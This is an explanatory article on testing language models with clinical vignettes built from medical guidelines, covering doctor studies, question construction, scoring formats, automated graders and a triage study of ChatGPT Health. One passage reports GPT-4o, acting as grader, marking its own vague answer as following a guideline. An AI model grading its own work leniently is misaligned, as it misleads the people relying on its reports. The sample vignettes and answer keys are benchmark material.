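# Clinical vignette testing of language models against medical guidelines: what it measures and where it misleads

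## What are guideline vignettes, and what did they measure in doctors?

A guideline vignette is a short written patient case that ends in a question whose correct answer follows from a published medical guideline. Researchers use these vignettes to test whether medical advice from language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, matches expert recommendations. Health researchers originally developed the method to measure doctors, and over about two decades they checked whether doctors' answers on paper matched what the same doctors did in the clinic. Their results conflict, and the reasons for the conflict affect how to interpret a model's score.

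### Guidelines, recommendations and answer keys

A clinical practice guideline is a document in which an expert body, such as a medical society or health ministry, recommends how to care for a specific group of patients. The panel that writes it gathers the relevant studies, judges how reliable they are, and drafts individual recommendations based on them.

A guideline recommendation ties an action to a population and a condition. *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China* (Sylvia, Xue and colleagues, 2017) describes a rule that village clinics and township health centers must refer patients with suspected tuberculosis to a facility at county level or above. The population is people with suspected tuberculosis, the condition is that they have come to a village clinic or township health center, and the action is referral. The rule doesn't apply to a patient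 already at a county hospital, because the testing should happen there. In other guidelines, the condition may be an age limit, a test result, a pregnancy or a drug that has already failed.

Many guideline bodies also grade each recommendation on the certainty of its evidence and on its strength. Under GRADE, the most widely used grading system, certainty has four levels, from high to very low, and reflects how confident the panel is in the estimated effect of a treatment. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and the panel lowers the grade if the trials were badly run, small or contradictory, or if they enrolled patients unlike those the recommendation covers. Strength reflects how sure the panel is that the benefits outweigh the harms. A strong recommendation means that nearly every patient described should get the treatment. A conditional (or "weak") recommendation means that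 the right choice depends on the patient's circumstances and wishes. Strength and certainty usually go together, but a panel may strongly recommend a treatment on poor evidence when the patient would probably die without it. Strength is harder than certainty to handle in test questions, because a conditional recommendation can leave two defensible answers to one case.

Vignettes are meant to test whether a person can apply a guideline, which is different from recalling it. Recall is stating what the guideline contains, such as which patients a village doctor must refer. To apply it, the doctor has to reach the decision it implies for a particular patient. For example, the doctor has to recognize that a man with three weeks of cough, night sweats and weight loss must be referred, although nobody has mentioned tuberculosis.

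The tester marks the response against an answer key, which is the answer the test counts as correct, and the score can depend heavily on how strict the key is. Sylvia and colleagues sent actors posing as patients with tuberculosis symptoms to Chinese clinics and hospitals. They counted a visit as correct if the doctor referred the patient, ordered a chest X-ray or ordered a sputum test, and they did not deduct points for useless or harmful drugs. By that key, doctors at county hospitals handled 90% of visits correctly. If the key had required a sputum test, which, unlike an X-ray, can confirm the disease, the figure would have been 5%.

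Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A doctor's vignette score might reflect knowledge, everyday practice, or just patience with forms, and researchers can only find out which by comparing the score with something outside the test.

### Where the method comes from

The vignette began in social research. *Methods to improve quality performance at scale in lower- and middle-income countries* traces it to Alexander and Becker, who in 1978 defined vignettes as "short descriptions of a person or a social situation" containing the factors thought to matter most to a respondent's judgment. Vignettes appealed to researchers because they made it possible to change one fact, keep the others the same and see how respondents' judgments changed.

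Medicine still uses vignettes this way. *Vignette Research Methodology* (Payton and Gould, 2022) describes cases written for newborn intensive care units in California, where doctors were giving antibiotics to many babies who had no infection. In two versions of a case, 97% and 89% of prescribers would stop the drugs at 48 hours once blood cultures came back negative. When the baby's breathing trouble took 72 hours to clear, only 48% would stop. Another case tested the effect of C-reactive protein alone, a blood marker of inflammation that is raised in about 20% of healthy newborns. About 30% of prescribers would start antibiotics because of it. National guidelines advised against routine reliance on such markers in 2018, but in preliminary data from a later round, prescribers were still acting on them.

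The clinical vignettes of the 2000s were broader, taking the doctor through a whole visit, from the patient's history to the treatment plan. Their designers wanted an inexpensive way to measure the quality of care. Medical charts were the usual source, but they contain only what the doctor wrote down. The best available measure was the standardized patient, a trained actor who presents a fixed case to a clinician, often unannounced. As Kwan, Daniels and colleagues (2019) explain in *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*, the researchers know what the patient has because they wrote the case, every doctor sees the same patient, and the doctor has no reason to act differently for an observer. But actors are expensive to train at the outset, and they cannot fake a fracture or a pregnancy.

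### The Peabody studies

John Peabody, a physician at the San Francisco VA Medical Center, and his colleagues compared the three methods. The first trial, *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction (2000)*, took place in 1997 at two Veterans Affairs (VA) clinics, which treat US military veterans. Twenty doctors each faced eight cases. The team scored the actors' reports, the vignette answers and the charts against the same criteria, drawn from national guidelines and local expert panels. Each score was the percentage of criteria the doctor met. The doctors averaged 76.2% with the actors, 71.0% on the vignettes and 65.6% by their charts.

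Peabody, Luck and colleagues (2004) found nearly the same result in a larger study, *Measuring the Quality of Physician Practice by Using Clinical Vignettes*. They randomly selected 116 doctors at two Veterans Affairs centers and two private ones to see actors, complete vignettes or do both. The cases covered chronic lung disease, diabetes, vascular disease and depression, each in a simple version and a version with a second illness. Average scores were 73% with actors, 68% on vignettes and 63% by chart. The order was the same across diseases and levels of training.

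Vignettes did better than charts partly because charts were often inaccurate. *Study finds computer "vignette" to be effective new way to measure quality* (2004), a press release from the University of California, San Francisco, mentions another study by Peabody's group in which charts were wrong about the doctor's diagnosis 43% of the time and correctly noted secondary diagnoses in only 27% of cases. Still, the vignettes' average was within about five points of the actors' figure, which is a respectable result for a test that a doctor can take at a desk.

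That result is about averages, though, and two sets of scores can have the same average but rank individual doctors quite differently. Aung, Montagu and colleagues (2012) found this in Myanmar, in *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality*. They watched 20 practitioners treat a real child with a fever and later an acted case with a life-size doll. For history-taking, the group averaged 4.1 points out of 5 with the children and 4.2 with the doll, but each practitioner's two scores agreed no better than chance. A study in seven Chinese provinces, *The Agreement Between Virtual Patient and Unannounced Standardized Patient Assessments*, compared computer cases with actor visits for the same clinicians. On a scale where 1 means identical scores, agreement was 0.37 for history-taking, 0.27 for the physical examination and -0.03 for tests ordered. The researchers had planned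 on far more data, but could match only 146 computer scores to their 720 visits.

The best evidence that vignettes can capture an individual doctor's habits comes from a French study, *Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes* (Rousseau, Rozenberg and Ravaud, 2015). It gave 30 obstetricians four vignettes each, based on the files of women with severe bleeding after childbirth. Two described the doctor's own past patients, with identifying details changed, and two described colleagues' patients. The final treatment chosen on paper matched the treatment in the file in 82% of the doctors' own cases and 48% of their colleagues'. In five of their own cases, obstetricians had removed the uterus at once, but on paper they tried other measures first, as guidelines advise. Rousseau and colleagues attributed such differences partly to the lack of a real hemorrhage's urgency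 and partly to the doctors' wish to look good.

### Doctors who know and do not do

Studies in poorer health systems found a much larger mismatch. In 2015 Sylvia and colleagues trained 21 local people to visit clinics in three Chinese provinces and complain of a fever and a persistent cough. If the doctor asked, they said that the cough had lasted two to three weeks and that they had night sweats and had lost weight. These symptoms clearly call for tuberculosis testing. Doctors managed 41% of the 274 visits correctly by the lenient key described above, and in 61% they gave antibiotics that do not treat tuberculosis.

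Some weeks later, fieldworkers returned to the village and township doctors with the same case as a vignette. One fieldworker played the patient, openly this time, and another took notes. The 243 participating doctors managed 81% of the vignettes correctly, 45 percentage points more than with the standardized patients. They also prescribed fewer antibiotics in the vignettes. Lack of knowledge can therefore explain only a small part of the poor care. Researchers call this difference between what clinicians know and what they do the "know-do gap".

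An earlier study in Delhi found a wider gap between vignettes and practice. Das, Kwan and colleagues (2015), in *Use of standardised patients to assess quality of tuberculosis care*, sent actors to 100 private providers, who handled 52 of 250 visits correctly. Sixty-nine of the providers also completed a vignette of suspected tuberculosis. According to a summary posted by co-author Pai (2015), 73% of them ordered a chest X-ray or a sputum test in the vignette, but only 10% did so for the actor. Daniels, Kwan and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients*, compared testing alone and put the gap at 47 percentage points in China and 62 in Delhi.

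### Why the results differ

American doctors did slightly more for the actors than they wrote in their vignette answers, while Chinese and Indian providers did far less. Advance warning cannot explain this difference, because the American and Chinese doctors had both been warned. The Americans knew that actors might visit during the coming year, and the Chinese doctors had agreed to such visits within six months. Only about 4% of the Chinese doctors later reported suspecting anyone.

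Part of the difference comes from scoring. Peabody's team averaged over many small criteria, so a doctor who asked good questions but missed one vital test still scored well. The tuberculosis studies scored a single decision, so a doctor who missed it scored zero. Having to write may also have lowered the American scores on paper, since it is easy to leave out a question when typing that would come naturally in conversation.

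The settings also differed. Peabody's subjects were hospital-trained physicians in well-equipped clinics. In the Chinese sample, no village doctor held the highest of the three medical certificates, and no village clinic had an X-ray machine. In Delhi, only 29 of the 100 providers had a standard medical degree. A vignette can remove such shortages. In *Irrational Use of Medicine in the Treatment of Presumptive Asthma*, a study of care in southwestern China, fieldworkers told providers to assume that they had any equipment they needed. But shortages do not explain everything. Chinese township centers with a working X-ray room managed 46% of the actors correctly, compared with 28% at centers without one, but that is still far below 81%. Referring a patient also requires no equipment. The doctors were not rushed either. On average, about one patient was waiting when the actor arrived at a township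 center, and fewer were waiting in the villages.

Sylvia and colleagues list financial motive among their explanations. Many Chinese clinics earned money from the drugs they sold, and a clinic that refers a patient loses a customer. The researchers also point out that most people with a cough do not have tuberculosis, so a doctor may reasonably prefer to wait and see, even though testing would protect the public.

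Later experiments in India on childhood diarrhea suggest that providers' beliefs about what patients want affect treatment more than financial incentives do. *Investigating the know-do gap in antibiotics prescribing* (Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues, 2025) found that 62% of providers who knew antibiotics were inappropriate prescribed them anyway. They did so because they believed patients wanted the drugs, and profit played no part. When the researchers tested patients' preferences, patients did not favor providers who gave antibiotics. An earlier study, *What drives poor quality of care for child diarrhea* (Wagner, 2024), examined why providers failed to give oral rehydration salts, a cheap and effective treatment. It attributed 42% of the shortfall to the belief that patients did not want the salts and only 5% to financial incentives.

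A vignette is best understood as measuring what a clinician can do when asked for their best answer, without interference from their surroundings. Aung and colleagues similarly called vignettes valid for measuring knowledge but much weaker for measuring practice. Vignette scores are close to scores for actual practice in well-run American clinics, where the surroundings interfere little, but they can be badly wrong in village clinics or Delhi storefronts.

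A language model does not get tired or collect fees, so two common explanations for why doctors do worse in practice than on paper don't apply to it. Its vignette score may still not carry over to patients any better than a doctor's, because a model depends on the information in its prompt, and a written vignette typically supplies the relevant facts in good order. The Chinese actors mentioned night sweats and weight loss only when asked, and the doctors asked roughly a third of the essential questions. Real patients are harder still, since, as Kwan and colleagues note, they often give a confused account of their symptoms. Even if a model can apply a recommendation as well as recite it, its vignette score doesn't show how well it would do when nobody has written the case out for it.

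## How is a guideline turned into test questions?

Even when a recommendation is a single sentence, testing a model on it takes a patient description, a question and an answer key. A mistake in any of these can make the model look better or worse than it is. Whoever writes the vignette also decides how much of the clinical work is left for the model.

### From recommendation to answer key

The question writer first chooses a recommendation specific enough for answers to be marked right or wrong. Many are too vague. For example, *Type 2 diabetes in adults* (2015), from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), begins by advising clinicians to tailor care to each person's needs, which is too general to give a short case a single right answer. The limits on metformin, the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes, are much easier to test. The kidneys clear metformin from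 the body, so when they fail, the drug can build up and cause lactic acidosis, a rare but dangerous excess of acid in the blood. Doctors judge kidney function by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which laboratories calculate from a blood test. A normal rate is 90 or above.

Next, the writer identifies which patients the rule covers and what its thresholds are. *MedGuideX* (2026), which describes a way to train models on guideline logic, represents a recommendation as a function Y = f(X), where X is the list of relevant facts about the patient and Y is the recommended action. The function checks yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the eGFR is below 30, until it reaches an action.

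For metformin, the thresholds come from two documents. NICE's guideline, last updated in February 2026, recommends that adults with kidney disease and an estimated filtration rate (eGFR) above 30 start metformin together with an SGLT-2 inhibitor, a drug that makes the kidneys pass sugar into the urine. From 20 up to 30, it recommends an SGLT-2 inhibitor with a different drug instead of metformin. The UK product label, emc's *Glucophage 500 mg film coated tablets*, sets a maximum daily dose of 2,000 mg at a filtration rate of 45 to 59 and 1,000 mg at 30 to 44. Below 30, patients must not take the drug. The label that the MHRA, the UK medicines regulator, publishes for the slower-acting "modified-release" tablets has the same limits in these ranges.

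The two documents conflict for a patient with an eGFR of exactly 30. She should not start metformin under NICE's bands, but the label allows her up to 1,000 mg a day. A careful question writer gives the patient a different eGFR. The writer cannot avoid the conflict by ignoring the label, because NICE expects clinicians to heed the contraindications in product labels (*Prescribing guide*, 2026).

The patient must then fit the chosen rule without triggering another. Metformin is also unsafe during dehydration, severe infection or unstable heart failure, so a patient who is meant to stay on it must have none of these. A short case cannot list every normal finding, so *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026), a study of software for telephone triage, told models to treat any finding the case did not mention as absent. Its cases also described complaints in patients' own words, because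 the guideline's vocabulary would have pointed to the answer.

The question should not hint at the answer, and the answer key should cover near misses as well as the correct answer. For a patient who takes 2,000 mg of metformin a day and has an eGFR of 26, "stop metformin" is correct and "halve the dose" is wrong, although halving would be correct at an eGFR of 40.

Finally, the writer checks the key against the current edition, and anyone who reuses the test must check it again. For example, a review by the EMA, the European Union's medicines regulator, extended metformin use to patients with filtration rates of 30 to 59, so an older question may have a stricter key. Such changes can come within months. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) compared the December 2025 and September 2026 versions of BMJ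 Best Practice, an online reference for clinicians. Editors had revised 283 of the US entries, 140 of them with substantive clinical changes.

### One rule written three ways

The simplest way to test the metformin limit is a recall question:

> Below what glomerular filtration rate is metformin contraindicated?

The expected answer is 30 mL/min. The question reveals that kidney function matters for this drug and that there is a cut-off, so the model only has to supply the number.

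The same rule can become a short case:

> A 68-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes takes modified-release metformin, 1,000 mg twice a day. Her eGFR is 26 ml/min/1.73 m², and three months ago it was 28. Should she keep taking metformin?

The correct answer is that she should stop the drug. Answering now requires knowing the limit and comparing it with her result, but the writer has already picked out the only drug and measurement that matter and put them side by side. The wording also suggests a problem, and a random guess would be right half the time. The earlier reading is included because it makes a brief dip from an illness such as dehydration unlikely.

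In the hardest version, the model gets a set of routine results:

> A 68-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and high blood pressure takes modified-release metformin 1,000 mg twice a day, amlodipine 5 mg daily and atorvastatin 20 mg daily. She feels well. Her annual blood results are below. What should happen next?

| Test | Result | Three months ago | Reference range |
|---|---|---|---|
| HbA1c (average blood sugar) | 51 mmol/mol | 52 | 20–41 |
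| Sodium | 139 mmol/L | 140 | 133–146 |
| Potassium | 4.9 mmol/L | 4.8 | 3.5–5.3 |
| Creatinine | 172 µmol/L | 163 | 45–84 |
| eGFR | 26 ml/min/1.73 m² | 28 | 90 or above |
| Hemoglobin | 113 g/L | 115 | 115–165 |
| ALT (liver enzyme) | 21 U/L | 24 | below 35 |
| Total cholesterol | 4.2 mmol/L | 4.1 | below 5.0 |

Here the drug is one of three and the deciding result is one of eight, and the vignette doesn't link them. Her blood sugar is well controlled for someone with diabetes, which might suggest leaving her treatment alone. The writer could make the case even harder by deleting the eGFR row, so that the model has to calculate the eGFR from her creatinine, age and sex.

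This version is the closest to what a doctor receives in practice, but it is also the hardest to mark. A good clinician would stop the metformin and also look into her kidney disease and mild anemia. The answer key therefore has to be a rubric, a list of weighted points, and the writer must decide how many points to give an answer that covers the anemia but leaves her on metformin. The three versions follow the three levels of *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), which has 319 recall questions, 852 written cases and 365 laboratory reports with no stated problem.

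### By hand, from a tree or with a model

Writing questions by hand is the oldest method and costs the most per question because each one takes a clinician's time, which limits coverage. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of current Australian rules, has 142 questions, all by one general practitioner who wrote the answer keys directly from the primary sources. With a single author, a misreading may go unnoticed. Human-written questions can also be carelessly worded or incomplete. For *Medmarks* (2026), physicians reviewed samples from widely used medical question sets, several of which come from exams, and found items that nobody could answer as written. Some referred to a missing heart tracing or photograph. Another asked what "blockers" are indicated for, and the reviewers had to guess that it meant beta-blockers.

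A second method starts from a decision tree, a chart of branching questions that lead to recommended actions. Some guideline bodies publish these trees. *MedGUIDE* (2025) gave a language model the trees of a US cancer network and had it list every path from the first question to a final action, then write a patient case for each path without revealing the action. Where a guideline exists only as prose, someone has to build the tree first. *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (2026) requires each branch to test a single variable or threshold and include the guideline sentence that justifies it, so a reviewer can check the tree line by line.

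Once the tree exists, new cases take little work to write and every branch gets covered. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) reports that MedGUIDE has 7,747 questions from 53 trees, and that a similar set has 7,458 cases from 440 guidelines. The typical faults come from combining branches mechanically. *CPGPrompt* (2026), which built cases on headache, back pain and prostate cancer, describes test values that cannot coexist in one patient and cases that lead to no action. Rare paths also get their own questions, just as common ones do, so the average score may not reflect the patients a clinic sees.

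The third method is to have a language model draft the cases and people check them. Drafting takes little effort, so most of the work is in the checking, and projects differ greatly in how much of it they do. Janiszewski and colleagues used 566 triage cases from the company that publishes the underlying guidelines. A model wrote the drafts, one nurse editor corrected them, and a second reviewed each case independently. If the two disagreed, they revised the case or threw it out. Five triage nurses then answered the remaining cases, and on the 50 that the company released publicly, their answers matched the key 94.4% of the time. A model that scores 98% on those cases is therefore agreeing with the key more often than experienced nurses do. Coverage of the 14 possible outcomes was uneven, with six having seven cases or fewer and two having only one.

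Bergamaschi and colleagues, at Google, automated much more of the process. Their software turned 354 US entries from BMJ Best Practice into lists of clinical facts and treatment trees, then wrote several patient cases for each item. It checked the cases using fixed rules and a model that compared each one with the source, and retried failed cases up to five times. This produced 32,621 cases, far more than clinicians could write or read. However, Gemini models extracted the rules, wrote the cases and marked the answers, and the models under test were Gemini models too. If the whole family misreads a recommendation in the same way, the error can pass through every stage and count as a correct answer. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia, Sidulova and Badano, 2025), a paper from the US Food and Drug Administration, lists leakage between models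 among the limitations of using one model to evaluate another.

The nurses' few hundred cases are better evidence for decisions about patients than the 32,621 automated ones, at least until clinicians have checked a random sample of the larger set and reported how many answer keys were wrong. The automated method is more useful for finding a model's weak spots, because it can cover unusual combinations of illnesses that a human author would probably never write.

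### Two tests built on NICE guidelines

For *Rapid improvement in ability of AI to reason using clinical guidelines*, Khattak and Townend (2026) wrote 201 scenarios based on 43 NICE guidelines, covering conditions such as heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes. They told 17 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to recommend drugs strictly according to NICE, and an automated system marked the 118,992 recommendations. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in 2024, did best with an F1 score of 73.0%. The best model from 2023, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 45.7%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2022, scored 32.1%.

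An F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's recommended drugs that are in the key and R is the share of the drugs in the key that the model recommended. Suppose the key is metformin and an SGLT-2 inhibitor. A model that recommends only metformin has P = 1 and R = 0.5, so it scores 0.67. A model that recommends both drugs and two unnecessary ones has P = 0.5 and R = 1, and also scores 0.67, even if one of the extra drugs is dangerous. An F1 of 73% therefore does not mean that 73% of patients got the right treatment. Khattak and Townend found occasional dangerous suggestions even from the top models, and accuracy fell when patients had several illnesses. Supplying the current guideline text improved the scores of all the most recent models.

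The ranking is now out of date. Later models include OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 to 3.8 Flash, and both companies have released newer ones since. On Bergamaschi and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave a fully acceptable plan in 83.1% of cases without looking anything up, but this can't be compared directly with o1-preview's 73.0% because the cases and marking were different. The 2026 study is still useful for showing how much scores jumped between model generations, which is a reason to distrust any verdict on "AI" based on one old model.

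The other NICE-based test is an openly released dataset, described in *Building a Silver-Standard Dataset from NICE Guidelines for Clinical LLMs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The team took ten guidelines, nine from NICE and one on severe allergic reactions from Resuscitation Council UK, and used OpenAI's o4-mini to pick out ten specific, usable statements from each. The same model scored every statement on five yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it dealt with drug treatment or monitoring, and the team dropped those that scored zero. For each remaining statement, o4-mini wrote five short patient descriptions and a question for each, with the original statement as the answer. The dataset contains about 500 sets of description, question and answer, and the descriptions average 31 words.

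Ding and colleagues use the term "silver standard" without defining it. In language research, it usually means a set of answers that software produced and people checked only in part, whereas experts write or check every answer in a gold standard. The dataset fits that description. One clinician, a co-author, reviewed 150 randomly chosen sets and found the patients realistic and the questions faithful to their answers. Without a second reviewer, we can't tell how often two clinicians would have disagreed. The answers are guideline sentences copied word for word, so the doubt is whether each sentence is the best answer to the question o4-mini wrote for it.

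The published results do little to settle that. The team gave four models the guideline text and told them to copy out the exact statement that answered the question, then measured how many words each response shared with the answer key. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3 scored 0.62, GPT-5 0.54, Phi-4-mini 0.52 and DeepSeek-R1 0.43. Phi-4-mini, a very small model, beat GPT-5 on another measure of overlap. These scores mostly reflect how well a model finds a sentence and copies it without adding anything. One of GPT-5's lowest-scoring answers concerned a patient with a life-threatening allergic reaction. It advised starting an adrenaline infusion, calling for expert help and repeating the injections until the infusion was running. The answer key was a sentence on how to mix the infusion. The reviewing clinician complained that GPT-5 had buried the right information in too much text.

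At least one of the dataset's answer keys is also out of date. It lists standard-release metformin as the first drug for adults with type 2 diabetes, which was NICE's advice when the team built the dataset. Since February 2026, NICE has recommended starting most patients on modified-release metformin and an SGLT-2 inhibitor, so a model that gives the current advice would lose marks.

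## How much of a score comes from the answer format and the marker?

Most tests of guideline knowledge either compare a short answer with the key or have a person or a language model judge a longer one. Ding and colleagues instead measured shared words. Both of the usual methods produce errors, and the required answer format can change what a model recommends. This was at the center of a 2026 dispute over how often ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, fails to send people with emergencies to hospital.

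### Exact matches and rubrics

Exact-match marking counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the key. It costs little to run, gives the same result every time and works well for letters, numbers and yes-or-no answers. When the answer is in words, it can mark a correct answer wrong because of its phrasing. An early release of *AusClinBench*, the test of Australian rules, marked "the entire limb" wrong because the key was "entire_limb". It also marked the range "2-6" wrong when a model typed it with a longer dash.

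These errors made the models look worse at reasoning than they were. Each model answered each question twice, once unaided and once with the rule in the prompt. Two wrong answers counted as a reasoning failure, which happened in 168 of 3,042 pairs. When the test's author read the questions behind most of these failures, he found many correct answers that were worded differently. He converted eleven questions so that models chose from a fixed list, and the last nine conversions cut the failures from 168 to 77.

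It is unclear how much of that drop came from fairer marking, because recognizing an answer in a list is also easier than producing it. The nine questions had accounted for 107 failures. Software that ignored capitals, dashes and an opening "a" or "the" would have marked only 25 of them correct, and most of the others were paraphrases that only a person could judge. On one converted question, the number of models that answered correctly without seeing the rule rose from none to 27 of 28. Every model's overall score rose by 0.3 to 4.8 points, although the models had not changed. The two leading models also moved ahead of the cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had been statistically tied with them.

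A rubric lets an answer earn partial credit regardless of its wording. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, physicians split each expected answer into separate criteria and weighted them by clinical importance. A safety-critical error cancelled all the points for that case. Some criteria also required the answer to name a supporting source, usually a Chinese guideline or consensus statement, although the prompt asked only for an interpretation of the case. A model could therefore reach the right conclusion and still lose points for not citing a source. The team justifies these criteria by saying that clinicians need to be able to check where a recommendation comes from. That is a reasonable requirement for a medical product, but the prompt should ask for sources if the test gives marks for them.

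Rubrics also tend to reward length, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. The same team told two models to give concise, default or detailed answers to 406 cases. The median answer from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, grew from about 500 characters to about 1,900. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores rose by an average of 0.058 for every extra 1,000 characters. Some of that gain may be deserved, because a detailed answer can contain more useful information, but it is large compared with the differences between models. On the written cases, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro ranked second, 0.011 ahead of Kimi-K3, but adjusting for length put Kimi-K3 ahead by 0.049. The adjustment did not change the order on the laboratory reports.

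### Automated graders and Cohen's kappa

Clinicians cannot mark tens of thousands of free-text answers, so large tests usually use a language model as an automated grader to compare each answer with the key or rubric. To check the grader, researchers have clinicians mark a sample of the same answers and measure how often the two agree. A simple agreement percentage can mislead, because if clinicians mark 90% of the answers correct, a grader that passes every answer will agree with them 90% of the time.

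Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the two markers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each passes an answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values above about 0.6 count as substantial agreement.

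Suppose that a doctor and a grader mark the same 100 answers:

| | Doctor: correct | Doctor: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Grader: wrong | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two markers agree on 90 of the 100 answers, so p_o is 0.90. Each passes 90% of the answers, so by chance both would pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of them and both would fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which makes p_e 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each marker had passed half of the answers, with the same ten disagreements, p_e would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80.

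The same effect appears in real data. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) turned 32,155 guideline recommendations into conversations between patients and clinicians. OpenAI's GPT-4o marked whether eight models could spot the recommendation in a conversation, name the guideline it came from, and follow it when writing the clinician's next reply. Kappa between GPT-4o and human markers was 0.84 for spotting, 0.62 for naming and 0.70 for following. GPT-4o and the human markers agreed about 95% of the time on naming, more often than on following. Kappa was still lower for naming because almost every title the models gave was wrong, which made agreement by chance very likely.

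These kappas leave out the hardest answers to mark. The human markers could give half marks but GPT-4o could not, and the team calculated kappa only from answers that the humans had marked fully right or fully wrong. For following a recommendation, the humans gave half marks to 44% of the sample. GPT-4o passed 43% of those answers and failed the rest. Passing all of them instead of failing them all would raise the sample's success rate by 44 points, so the kappa of 0.70 is weak support for the published rates, which range from 22% to 63%.

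GPT-4o was also one of the eight models tested, and Tan and colleagues found that it had graded one of its own answers generously. One guideline recommends tebentafusp, an immunotherapy, for advanced uveal melanoma, a cancer of the eye. GPT-4o's answer to the patient was that newer treatments such as immunotherapy might be an option. As grader, it marked this answer as following the guideline because tebentafusp is an immunotherapy, although a patient or doctor could not have learned from the answer which drug to ask about. The team found the error while reading 20 of GPT-4o's answers, too few to show how common such errors are.

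The Chinese physicians' benchmark has better evidence that its grader is reliable. Three physicians who had not written the rubrics marked 1,296 criteria in answers to 159 laboratory reports. The grader's kappa against their majority vote was 0.861. Each physician's kappa against the other two averaged 0.810, so on this material the grader was about as reliable as a doctor. Agreement was lower on whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly to the patient, with a kappa of 0.697 for the grader and 0.48 to 0.69 for the individual physicians. A better grader will not fix the score where doctors disagree this much about what deserves a mark.

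However, all of those answers came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the check cannot show whether the grader gives higher scores to some models' writing styles. It also did not cover the benchmark's 852 written cases.

### The ChatGPT Health study

Two days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, researchers at the Mount Sinai health system in New York began testing how well it judged urgency. Their study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), used 30 scenarios. They wrote each one twice, once with test results and vital signs and once with only symptoms and history. Each of the resulting 60 vignettes ran in 16 variants, for a total of 960 messages. The variants changed the patient's race and gender, and they included or left out a remark that might sway the model, such as someone playing down the symptoms,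 and an obstacle to getting care.

Each message ended with strict instructions. ChatGPT Health had to rely only on the information given, explain itself in at most 150 words, state its confidence as a percentage and choose one of four letters:

- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency room now

The model had to choose a letter even when it would normally have replied with a question. Three physicians on the team set the correct letters using published guidelines. Their agreement was 0.90 on Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two markers. For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighboring letters.

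ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of the emergencies, advising less urgent care than the patient needed. It also over-triaged 64.8% of the cases that could have been managed at home. The under-triage figure was widely repeated. Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), said the tool had under-triaged more than half of the cases needing emergency care, though it added that the tool had generally handled clear-cut emergencies well. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reported the figure as 52% of "true emergencies".

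The 51.6% under-triage rate represents 33 of 64 responses, all to four vignettes about two patients. One was a 36-year-old with asthma who had been wheezing for 12 hours despite four uses of a rescue inhaler. The other was a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes and early diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient with asthma in 28 of 32 responses and the patient with ketoacidosis in 5 of 32.

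During peer review, the team added four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency room in response to all 128 messages about these conditions. Counting them would bring the under-triage rate down to 33 of 192, or 17%. With or without them, the rate doesn't estimate how often the product misses emergencies in general, because it depends on which conditions the researchers chose. The team sent the extra messages on January 27, and OpenAI may have changed the model by then.

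A reviewer had raised most of the later objections before publication. The reviewer asked about the small number of emergencies, suggested letting the model answer in its own words, and noted that the 960 messages were not 960 independent tests, because the variants barely affected the answers. In their replies to the reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues confirmed that they had tried no other wording of the prompt. They defended the fixed answer letters as reproducible and less open to interpretation afterward, but also listed them as a limitation. They argued that real patients' messages are less clear than vignettes, so the true error rate was probably at least as high as the one they measured.

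### The same cases in other formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues at Macquarie University in Sydney tested that prompt directly. Their 2026 paper, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, reports two studies, and the second partly reverses the findings of the first.

For the first study, the team used 17 scenarios of its own, which language models had drafted under a physician's direction. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google judged the cases under Mount Sinai's rules and then as ordinary patient messages with free-text replies. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.1%. The team also ran an asthma case 25 times per model in each of two answer formats, changing nothing else. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of the 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. The count rose from 4 to 25 for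 GPT-5.2 and from 6 to 25 for Gemini 3 Flash. The two Claude models recommended emergency care in all 25 runs in both formats. The first version of the paper contained only this study, and its title attributed triage failure to the format and "not model capability".

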